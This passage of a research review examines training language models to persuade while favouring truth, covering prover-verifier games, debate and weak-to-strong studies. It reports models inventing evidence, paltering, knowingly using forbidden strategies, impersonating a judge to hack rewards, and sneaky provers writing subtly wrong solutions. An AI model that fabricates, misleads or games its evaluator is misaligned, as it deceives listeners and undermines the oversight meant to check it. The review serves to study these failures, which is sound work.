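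Kirchner and colleagues also tested a stricter reward, under which the helpful prover earns the verifier's score for a correct solution and a fixed penalty of −2 for an incorrect one. Training went worse with this reward, even though it always puts correctness first. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, which let the verifier recognize the role without checking the math. A small classifier could still easily tell the roles apart late in training with the strict reward, but was close to chance by the last round with the less strict one. They hadn't tuned the strict version thoroughly, so its poor performance may be fixable. Anyone who retrains the listener during persuasion training should check whether it is learning the usual style of honest arguments instead of what makes an argument valid.

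### What the game achieved

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems and its solutions became easier for people to check. The main human test collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors. By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training, although the trained model was substantially more accurate. So explanations that were clearer to a small model were also clearer to people, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. Truth-conditioned training with a simulated listener would also depend on this generalization from one listener to another.

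The sneaky prover also improved. Early in training, one of its answers to a question about leftover lemonade rambled about the seller's relatives. A later answer correctly added up the area of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, then divided by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers. It gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its final answer was based on four gallons instead of three and came to $100 per roommate instead of $75. In a pilot study, contractors got worse at judging sneaky solutions over the rounds. The pilot had only ten contractors, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

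The same model plays both the honest and the deceptive role, depending on its instructions, so training improves both kinds of explanation. The trained model can be honest when told to, but it is unclear what it would do on a question where nobody had assigned it a role.

The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked when the verifier's training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the answers were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting tricks. The result of a persuasion experiment with only one listener could easily depend on which listener was chosen.

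All of the problems were grade-school math with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test other subjects, because they had trained on only one dataset. They predicted that training on a varied set of subjects could lead to clear explanations in areas without labels. They left the more realistic case, where only some problems have trusted answers, to future work, and suggested that the verifier could then use signals such as whether a model's answers are consistent. Grade-school math is also very different from contested questions, since anyone with enough time can check each step.

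### Separating the answer from the explanation

Training the game's helpful prover to be convincing as well as correct lowered its accuracy. It reached about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026) give these figures for the earlier study in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, where they try to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" learns only to find the right answer. A "translator" then turns the solver's work into an explanation that a verifier can check, and is penalized if its final answer differs from the solver's.

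On a test set of 1,024 math problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the solver with its translator got 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game, with one model doing both jobs, reached only 22.3%. That comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, since they note that their single prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They reported that the explanations generally became shorter and better structured, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

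The check that the two answers match is the interesting part for persuasion because it doesn't require a label. Trainers could ask a model plainly whether a four-day week raises output, record its answer, and then penalize it for arguing the other side, even though nobody knows which side is right. This would directly discourage a model from choosing a side to please its listener. Kim and Lee had labels for everything and used them in the rest of the reward, so they haven't shown that this would work on unlabeled claims. The check also covers only the conclusion, so a translator could keep the solver's answer but give reasons the solver never used.

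### Removing the truth condition

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without roles, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. They stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. By then, a model that had started out fairly good at grade-school math had learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Accuracy took longer to fall that far in later rounds, after the verifier had been trained on earlier failures, and with some of the larger verifiers it eventually stayed above 20% for all 8,000 training steps. A better verifier can therefore partly substitute for making the prover's reward depend on correctness. But the researchers used labels to retrain the verifier, so the prover's training still depended on those labels indirectly.

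Wei and colleagues used no such correction. They trained prosecutor models on 1,121 Old Bailey cases for 100 steps against a fixed juror model. The juror was either neutral, starting at a 50% probability of guilt, or stubborn, starting at 10% and resistant to changing its estimate. On 100 cases not used in training, the average effect on the stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

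A juror who starts at 0.10 and moves by 0.86 ends at 0.96, which leaves little room to distinguish strong cases from weak ones. If half of the defendants had been innocent, the juror would have put the innocent ones at 0.92 or higher on average, and the persuasion asymmetry would have been at most 0.08. A reward that ignores the truth can produce a persuader whose success is almost no evidence of who is right.

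The prosecutors became more persuasive partly by making things up. Against the stubborn juror, they went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six. In a case about a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor, the trained model cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trials in the dataset took place between 1674 and 1913. It also told the juror that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". The model did this despite instructions to be honest about what it presented.

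The setup probably made fabrication more rewarding than it would be elsewhere, because the juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Real jurors, and most people reading an argument online, know that evidence can be false. But skepticism didn't protect the juror. By the end of training, the prosecutor presented false information in 73% of cases with the neutral juror and nearly all cases with the stubborn one. A listener who is harder to persuade gives the model a stronger incentive to invent evidence more convincing than the real evidence.

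Wei and colleagues also tested the trained prosecutors in two settings they hadn't trained on, one where a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advises a patient. Fabrications rose substantially in both, and more than doubled for the larger model. The prosecutors seem to have learned something closer to "say whatever helps" than something narrow about Victorian trials. The increase is direct evidence that persuasion training can change how a model argues about unfamiliar subjects, though a good habit may not spread as easily as this bad one did.

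### A claim that persuasion generalizes better than truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) compared persuasion and truth as goals in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* and concluded that persuasion produces more transferable reasoning, which appears to conflict with the other findings. If their conclusion held for honest argument on unlabeled claims, adding a truth condition to the reward might make generalization worse.

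The researchers evolved written instructions for debaters rather than training a model's weights. They started with 35 instructions in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. Two copies of a model read a story and followed their instructions while arguing for different answers to a question about it. A judge who hadn't read the story then picked an answer. Instructions survived in the persuasion condition if they won debates, and in the truth condition if the two debaters together helped the judge find the correct answer. After each generation, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family, except one family of deliberately bad instructions, and had a model write variations on the rest.

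"Generalization" here means the gap between the judge's accuracy on the questions used for evolution (the original questions) and on new questions from the same reading test. Persuasion had the smaller gap in 83% of conditions, by up to 13.94%. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better results on new questions. For example, instructions that led to 76% accuracy on the original questions and 75% on new ones would have a much smaller gap than instructions that led to 95% and 75%, but would do no better on new questions. In the study, truth optimization often did better on the original questions, and persuasion frequently matched or beat it on the new ones.

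The training sets were also small, with 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions. Instructions chosen because they worked on three questions may have worked by luck, and rewarding persuasion had its largest advantage in small sets like these. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, rewarding truth did slightly better. So the study gives a reason to train on many claims, but it doesn't show that rewarding truth makes models generalize poorly. It also doesn't test whether training on checkable claims carries over to uncheckable ones, because both sets of questions came from the same reading test.

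It also shows that a reward for winning can favor deception. In one run with the smallest model, logical strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones, which started from instructions such as to lie and to invent data, overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues therefore warn against using persuasion as the only goal and suggest combining it with a reward for truth.

### Rewarding fair arguments

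If Wei and colleagues had added a truth condition to the reward, their prosecutors would have lost reward for inventing a witness against an innocent defendant, but would still have gained it for inventing one against a guilty defendant.

The researchers' attempts to reduce fabrication are therefore useful for truth-conditioned training too. Before any training, giving the prosecutors a list of permitted and forbidden strategies reduced misaligned strategies per case by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. First training the smaller model on clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought its reduction to 45%. But the prosecutors quickly returned to forbidden strategies once the researchers began rewarding them for belief shift. Just before using a forbidden strategy, they sometimes acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was forbidden.

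Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues had another model check each argument for 11 misaligned strategies, such as misrepresenting evidence or issuing threats, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. After 200 steps, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer of these strategies, but their persuasiveness improved less. Belief shift rose by 26% to 27%, compared with about 76% for the smaller model without the penalty (from 0.49 to 0.86). Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave a better trade-off. Misaligned strategies fell by 60% to 72%, while belief shift improved by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one.

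A combined reward would subtract this penalty from the signed belief shift:

R = y(p₁ − p₀) − 0.3k,

where k is the number of misaligned strategies in the argument. Suppose the defendant is guilty and the juror starts at 0.10. An argument that uses two misaligned strategies and takes the juror to 0.96 earns 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26. A fair argument that only gets the juror to 0.50 earns 0.40. Without the penalty, the unfair argument would earn more than twice as much as the fair one. The example assumes that the checker catches both violations, and a model under pressure to persuade would probably look for ones it misses.

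Trainers need to know whether the defendant is guilty to compute the first part of this reward, but for the second they only need to compare what the prosecutor said with the evidence on record. They could therefore keep penalizing invented evidence on unlabeled claims, as long as they had the sources the model was supposed to use. The penalty wouldn't teach the model which side to take, but it could prevent some of the worst ways of arguing for either. There is some evidence that the effect carries over to other settings. Prosecutors trained with the penalty also used fewer misaligned strategies in the house-selling and nutrition settings, where they had never been penalized.

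However, the penalty mostly reduced coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortions, including false information, were harder to remove, and they matter most to a listener who can't check the facts. The rules are also fairly permissive. Wei and colleagues count priming, time pressure and telling people what confirms their existing beliefs among the 31 "aligned" strategies, and allow a prosecutor to leave out evidence that helps the defendant. A model could avoid all 11 forbidden strategies, argue only for true conclusions, and still give its listener a badly misleading picture of the evidence.

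## Would true claims win the argument even without an honest speaker?

Suppose researchers train a model with a truth-conditioned reward, test it on claims that had no labels in training, and find that its listeners end up closer to the truth. A model that had only learned to persuade might get the same result, because true claims often have better evidence behind them. The result alone therefore wouldn't show that the model had learned to argue honestly.

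How much this matters depends on how large an advantage true claims naturally have over false ones. When one speaker talks to one listener, the advantage is usually small or hard to measure, unless the speaker has to stick to accurate statements. An opposing speaker can increase the advantage, mainly when the judge can and will check the arguments.

### How a skilled persuader could look honest

A model arguing for a true claim can usually draw on records, measurements and examples that fit together. It has less evidence for a false claim, so it may do better by inventing some, provided the listener doesn't notice.

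Here is a simple illustration with invented numbers. Sound arguments move a listener 20 points toward a true claim but only 5 points toward a false one. An invented argument moves the listener 20 points if it succeeds and 0 if the listener spots the problem, which happens with probability d. A model that has learned only to persuade will use whichever kind of argument works better on average, so its persuasion asymmetry is

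A = 20 − max(5, 20(1 − d)).

A is 0 when the listener never spots an invention and 10 when the listener spots half of them. Once the listener spots three quarters or more, inventing things no longer helps the model, and A levels off at 15. The model's disposition is the same in all three cases, so the differences in A come only from the listener.

This also affects which side a model chooses. If the listener spots half of all fabrications, a model that aims only to persuade can expect to gain 20 points by arguing for a true claim and 10 by arguing for a false one. It will pick the true side, as an honest arguer would, unless the false side is easier to make persuasive.

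Truth may not have much of an advantage, though. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) sets out both possibilities. People aren't especially gullible and tend to respond to strong arguments, which true claims supply more of. But a speaker who ignores the truth can use the most compelling argument imaginable, and an invented eyewitness may be more compelling than a real but dull document. If so, a speaker who aimed only to persuade would invent evidence for true and false claims alike, and truth would have no advantage with listeners who couldn't tell real evidence from invented evidence.

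Finnveden's essay for Forethought suggests helping listeners spot-check the parts of an AI's argument, so that they could be more skeptical of unsupported statements and still believe the supported ones. In the illustration, this would raise d.

### When one speaker argues both ways

Costello and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who started between 25 and 75, so that everyone's belief had room to rise or fall. The participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue either for or against it.

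| Speaker | Shift toward the theory | Shift away from it | Asymmetry | Accuracy of claims for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 | 77 / 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 | 11.2 | +6.4 | 90 / 91 |

The asymmetry column treats every conspiracy theory as false, which is only roughly right. Another AI model with internet access assigned the accuracy scores, which run from 0 to 100.

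In the first two experiments, arguments against conspiracy theories were not significantly more persuasive on average than arguments for them, even though the arguments for them contained more inaccurate claims. With the safeguards removed, participants also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative. But large changes of mind were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for it.

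An instruction to use only accurate arguments changed the result, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began by defending the theory, then turned against it as it brought in accurate information, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. But even when the model followed instructions, arguing for conspiracy theories worked less well than arguing against them.

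A model given truth-conditioned training could therefore argue more persuasively for true unlabeled claims than for false ones after learning only not to make things up. The fabrication penalty that Wei and colleagues used might be enough to teach this. The model would still argue for whichever side it was assigned, but it would have less to say for false claims.

The evidence from a quiz experiment is less clear. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people. Some took a ten-question quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker toward either the right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers could win a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders could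 win one for being persuasive.

People gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. These rates overstate truth's advantage, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The difference between the sizes of these two effects was not statistically significant.

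That comparison is biased in the other direction, because accuracy had only 29.8 points of room to rise and 70.2 to fall. Claude corrected about 41% of the errors and turned about 22% of the right answers into wrong ones. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the gain in accuracy grew to 15.3 points and the loss shrank to 10.9. So truth probably had some advantage in this quiz, but its apparent size depends heavily on the measure.

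Finnveden cites an older evaluation, "web of lies", as a sign that models were much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. The model argues for the correct answer to a question in half of the conversations and for the incorrect one in the other half. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, shows that the earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra moved people 21 points toward correct answers and 1 point toward incorrect ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, also an earlier model, the figures were 20 and 3.

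Human persuaders in the same evaluation managed 20 and 23, although with margins of error of 13 or 14 points. If the true answers had been easier to argue for, the humans should have benefited too. It seems more likely that these models were bad at arguing for falsehoods or reluctant to do so. GPT-4o's results on conspiracy theories suggest that newer models may not share this weakness.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues help explain where truth's advantage comes from. The researchers chose difficult questions, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their answers. The truth had no advantage when the advisor just stated which answer was correct, without a conversation. This makes sense if truth's advantage depends on the listener's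 own knowledge, because a bare statement gives listeners no argument to check against what they know.

Their participants were also poor at noticing bad advice. Without feedback on the right answers, an advisor that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, the wrong advisor persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. People asking about unlabeled claims usually get no such feedback, or get it years later.

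### Misleading with true statements

GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.8 points even when instructed to use only accurate arguments. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. A speaker can do this by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two facts side by side so that the listener infers a link.

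Someone arguing that governments secretly spray chemicals from airliners could point out that rainwater contains aluminum, that governments have funded research into cooling the planet with airborne particles, and that officials have kept other programs secret. All three of these statements are true, so a fact-checker who examined each one separately would find nothing wrong.

Persuasion didn't require inaccurate claims in any of the three experiments. Among the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points. Costello and colleagues also argue that the model could identify which claims to avoid, since it misled in other ways when it had to be accurate. If so, its false statements in the earlier experiments were not just mistakes.

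A rule about accuracy doesn't prevent paltering, because the problem is what the speaker leaves out. Suppose 14 of 20 equally good studies point against a claim and the other six support it. A speaker who describes only those six has said nothing false, but a listener who takes them for a fair sample will think all the evidence supports the claim. However carefully the listener checks the six, that impression won't be corrected until someone mentions the other 14.

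### Adding an opponent

In a debate, the other speaker has a reason to mention facts that the first leaves out. Costello and colleagues tested corrections after participants had talked with a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. They told participants that the AI had misled them, and another copy of it rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This shows that people can drop a false belief once someone supplies the missing information, but it wasn't a fair debate, since the correction came last and the researchers endorsed it.

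The best-known evidence that competition favors truth is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. This is close to what the rival explanation predicts, because the debaters got better at winning and truth still benefited. But as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out, debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the text themselves, so some of the benefit came from debaters finding relevant passages for them. That helps less when the evidence is public and people disagree about what it means.

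*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also tested debate without hidden evidence. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with letting the judge hear only the proposer's defense, adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by roughly 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added almost nothing.

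In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, so it had little to contribute. The judges also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. It summarized the critic's objection when it should have checked it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a critic seems unlikely to help a judge that has stopped checking the evidence.

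Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Human judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single AI consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

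The consultant argued for true and false answers about equally often. If true answers had been noticeably easier to argue for, accuracy should have risen, but it didn't. The success of debate is harder to interpret because the judges who read debates started out worse than chance, which left them more room to improve, and 57.6% accuracy is still not far above chance.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. Training a persuader against a simulated listener like Gemma would do very little to favor the truth.

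### Training against an opponent

These experiments left the debaters' weights unchanged. During training, a model can learn what persuades a particular judge, and truth may then lose its advantage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with competition-style math problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A model wrote solutions, and its reward was the share of a weaker judge model's votes that were for "correct". The reward never used the real answers.

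With no opponent, the solver's accuracy rose at first and then fell. For a while, solving the problem was the easiest way to convince the judge, so correct solutions had an advantage. That advantage ended when the solver found easier ways, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, whose reward was the share of votes that went against the solver. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the real answers.

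In another test, the solver had instructions to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instructions, and the solver went back to solving the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. This is an example of the rival explanation, since the solver was rewarded only for convincing the judge and still ended up looking honest.

The same reward made the critic less honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws. It often conceded early in training, but rarely did by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it gave a verdict, the critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. A round of rebuttal from the solver partly made up for the weaker judge.

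One of their smaller experiments used a reward very close to truth-conditioned persuasion training. They froze the solver's answers and rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. The critic learned this only slowly, although it learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when rewarded for that alone. The hard part was therefore getting the judge to accept the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were noisy. This suggests that true claims had only a weak advantage with that judge. The experiment covered only math problems with known answers, so it can't show how such a critic would treat unlabeled claims.

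Kenton and colleagues say their most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to domains without verifiable ground truth. They expect judges in those domains to find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from flattery or arguments that merely sound plausible.

### Where the advantage should shrink

Truth should have less of an advantage when there is little evidence for it. In the earlier illustration, sound arguments were worth 20 points for a true claim and 5 for a false one. Suppose they are worth only 8 and 5, as they might be for a forecast about next decade's economy. If the listener spots half of all invented arguments, truth has no advantage, because an invented argument earns an average of 10 points on either side. Even if the listener spots every invented argument, truth's advantage is only 3 points.

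Strong prior beliefs can also keep true claims from winning. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a false general belief about a subject before they read the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when its assigned belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was true, so the same debates pushed it further toward whichever belief it was assigned. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, however, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% despite the false belief. Costello and colleagues found that arguments against conspiracy theories worked less well, relative to arguments for them, on people more inclined to believe in conspiracies generally.

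Confidence probably helps the truth when it reflects knowledge and hurts it when it reflects loyalty or habit, as it often does on many contested public questions. Truth helped only with confident participants, perhaps because people who answer a physics question confidently have some relevant knowledge, which a true argument can build on and a false one has to overcome. The judges' false beliefs came from an instruction, so the two findings need not conflict.

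Long arguments cause a different problem, since a listener can check only a limited amount of text. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. That trade-off would be worse for a question about economics or medicine, where a fair summary of the evidence might need several pages.

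Occasional mistakes by the judge can also do more damage than their number suggests. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, proved that on some problems a judge's errors multiply the mistakes debaters make while learning. For example, debaters might learn the right answers after only ten mistakes if the judge is always correct, but 20 wrong verdicts could raise that to the order of 200 mistakes. This is a worst-case result, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary questions.

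This makes selective honesty harder to detect. A pure persuader would tend to look honest about chemistry and court records, where evidence is plentiful and listeners can check it, and less honest about next decade's economy. A selectively honest model would show the same pattern for a different reason. Researchers can distinguish the two only with a suitable baseline, such as a model trained to persuade on the same claims without the truth condition. Questions with no fact of the matter are an exception, because neither side has the advantage of being true. If a model avoids overselling its position on them, that advantage can't be the reason.

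## What do easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong results suggest?

Trainers can only reward a model for being right about claims they can label, and those tend to be the easier ones. Researchers use two kinds of studies to test how well models do beyond those claims. In easy-to-hard studies, they train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones. In weak-to-strong studies, they train a strong model on labels from a weaker model that often gets the answer wrong.

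These studies measure whether a model finds the right answer, and none of them involves persuasion. Finding the right answer is only part of honest arguing, but a model that chooses its own side has to do it before it can argue for the truth.

Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong results are fairly encouraging. Models often answer hard questions almost as well after training on easy questions as after training on hard ones, and strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels usually become more accurate than the supervisor. The results are worst when the labels record people's preferences or when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to predict. Contested claims are likely to have both problems.

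### Easy examples and hard questions

The simplest method is to show a model easy questions with their answers and then ask it hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mostly did this with the largest Llama 2 model, using eight or ten solved examples at a time. The questions covered school science, college science and math, trivia and math word problems. The researchers defined "hard" in seven ways, including grade level, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps.

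They measured success by the "supervision gap recovered":

(easy − none) / (hard − none).

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after it has seen easy examples, hard examples or none. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap.

In the main experiments, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. They recovered less as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

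Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, almost regardless of difficulty. They suggest the examples may activate a general internal representation of truth. If so, the same representation might help a model argue honestly about unlabeled claims. But the results would look the same if the examples had activated a representation of what textbooks say, since textbooks and exam keys agree on nearly all such questions. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions before.

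People also label easy questions more accurately than hard ones. Hase and colleagues corrupted the labels, making errors twice as common on hard questions as on easy ones. Training on easy questions worked better once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. So leaving doubtful claims out of persuasion training may do less harm than it seems. Clear-cut claims might be enough to teach a model to pick the right side on harder ones, even if they teach it little about how to argue when informed people disagree.

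Training on easy chess puzzles can fail to help models solve much harder ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles that people find easy, with a maximum difficulty rating of 800 to 1300 depending on the run. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or beyond. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

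### An evaluator trained on easy math

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that judges answers might generalize to harder problems than a model that produces them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition math problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. For levels 4 and 5, they kept the questions but withheld the answers.

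The method has three steps:

1. Train a "generator" to write solutions, using easy problems only.
2. Train an "evaluator" on solutions to easy problems in which each step is marked right or wrong.
3. Have the generator write many solutions to a hard problem and the evaluator score them.

The scores have two uses. The first, re-ranking, counts each solution as a vote for its final answer and gives more weight to solutions with higher scores. With re-ranking over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions, with the same kind of training on easy problems, reached 46.0% at best. This comparison is rough because the numbers of solutions differ, but Sun and colleagues also found that weighted voting consistently beat majority voting when the numbers were equal, and by more on the harder problems.

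The second use is as a reward for further training. Here are the results for a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, under two training methods called PPO and DPO:

| Further training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy problems, no evaluator | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO on all problems, with evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
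| DPO on easy problems, with evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on all problems, with evaluator | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

The 34.0% was the headline result because it beat the previous best of 33.0%, from a model trained on every level. But nearly all of the improvement came from easy problems. The increase on hard ones, from 14.9% to 16.0%, is about three more problems out of roughly 260. DPO did just as well without training on any hard problems, and adding them lowered its accuracy on hard problems to below its starting point. With a different set of training solutions, PPO did somewhat better, raising accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%.

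The equivalent for persuasion would be to train a judge on arguments about labeled claims, then use it on arguments about unlabeled ones. These results suggest that such a judge would be more useful for choosing among finished arguments than for training the model that writes them. A model has far more opportunity to find arguments the judge overrates when thousands of training steps reward it for doing so. This is consistent with what Kenton and colleagues saw, where the solver learned to exploit its judge.

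The approach also worked to some extent for programming. An evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. For the 34-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 6.0% with a single program to 10.7%. On competition problems, the share rose from 1% to 3%, but there were only 100 of these problems.

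These were small open models by today's standards, and leading models now solve much harder math, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. But evaluators may still generalize to harder problems better than generators do, as they did here.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Easy-to-hard studies assume that the labels are right. Weak-to-strong studies drop that assumption. Burns and colleagues were interested in how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people:

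1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that can be expected of the student.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered":

(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

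If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0.

A student can score high on this measure and still repeat most of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes/no questions wrong, and the student corrects 15 of those mistakes, repeats the other 25, and keeps every right answer. The student scores 0.75 because it made 15 of the 20 corrections that even the ceiling model would have made.

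Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Gap recovered with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, including ethics, common sense and sentiment | More than 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
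| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for large students, when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4, but only by using correct labels to decide when to stop training |

The last task, reward modeling, is the closest to persuasion. A reward model learns from people's choices between replies, and developers then use its scores to train a chatbot. Deciding which of two arguments is fairer or better supported is a similar judgment. The supervisor's labels taught the student much less on this task than on the others, and Burns and colleagues left open why.

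The large improvement on language tasks came from training the student partly on its own predictions. The target for each question was a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's prediction, with the prediction rounded to 0 (false) or 1 (true). Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student's prediction rounds to 1. If that prediction has a weight of 0.75, the largest used, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825.

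Rounding a slight leaning to a certainty helps a student whose judgment is better than its supervisor's, but it could harm honest arguing on uncertain claims. A model trained this way on forecasts might pick the right side more often and still leave its listeners much too sure. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether this would happen.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

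A student can also earn a perfect training score by predicting what its supervisor would say. Christiano and colleagues worried about this kind of label prediction in their human simulator, and Burns and colleagues tested for it. They found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some of the mistakes. On preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate early in training, then less accurate as they started to fit the supervisor's errors.

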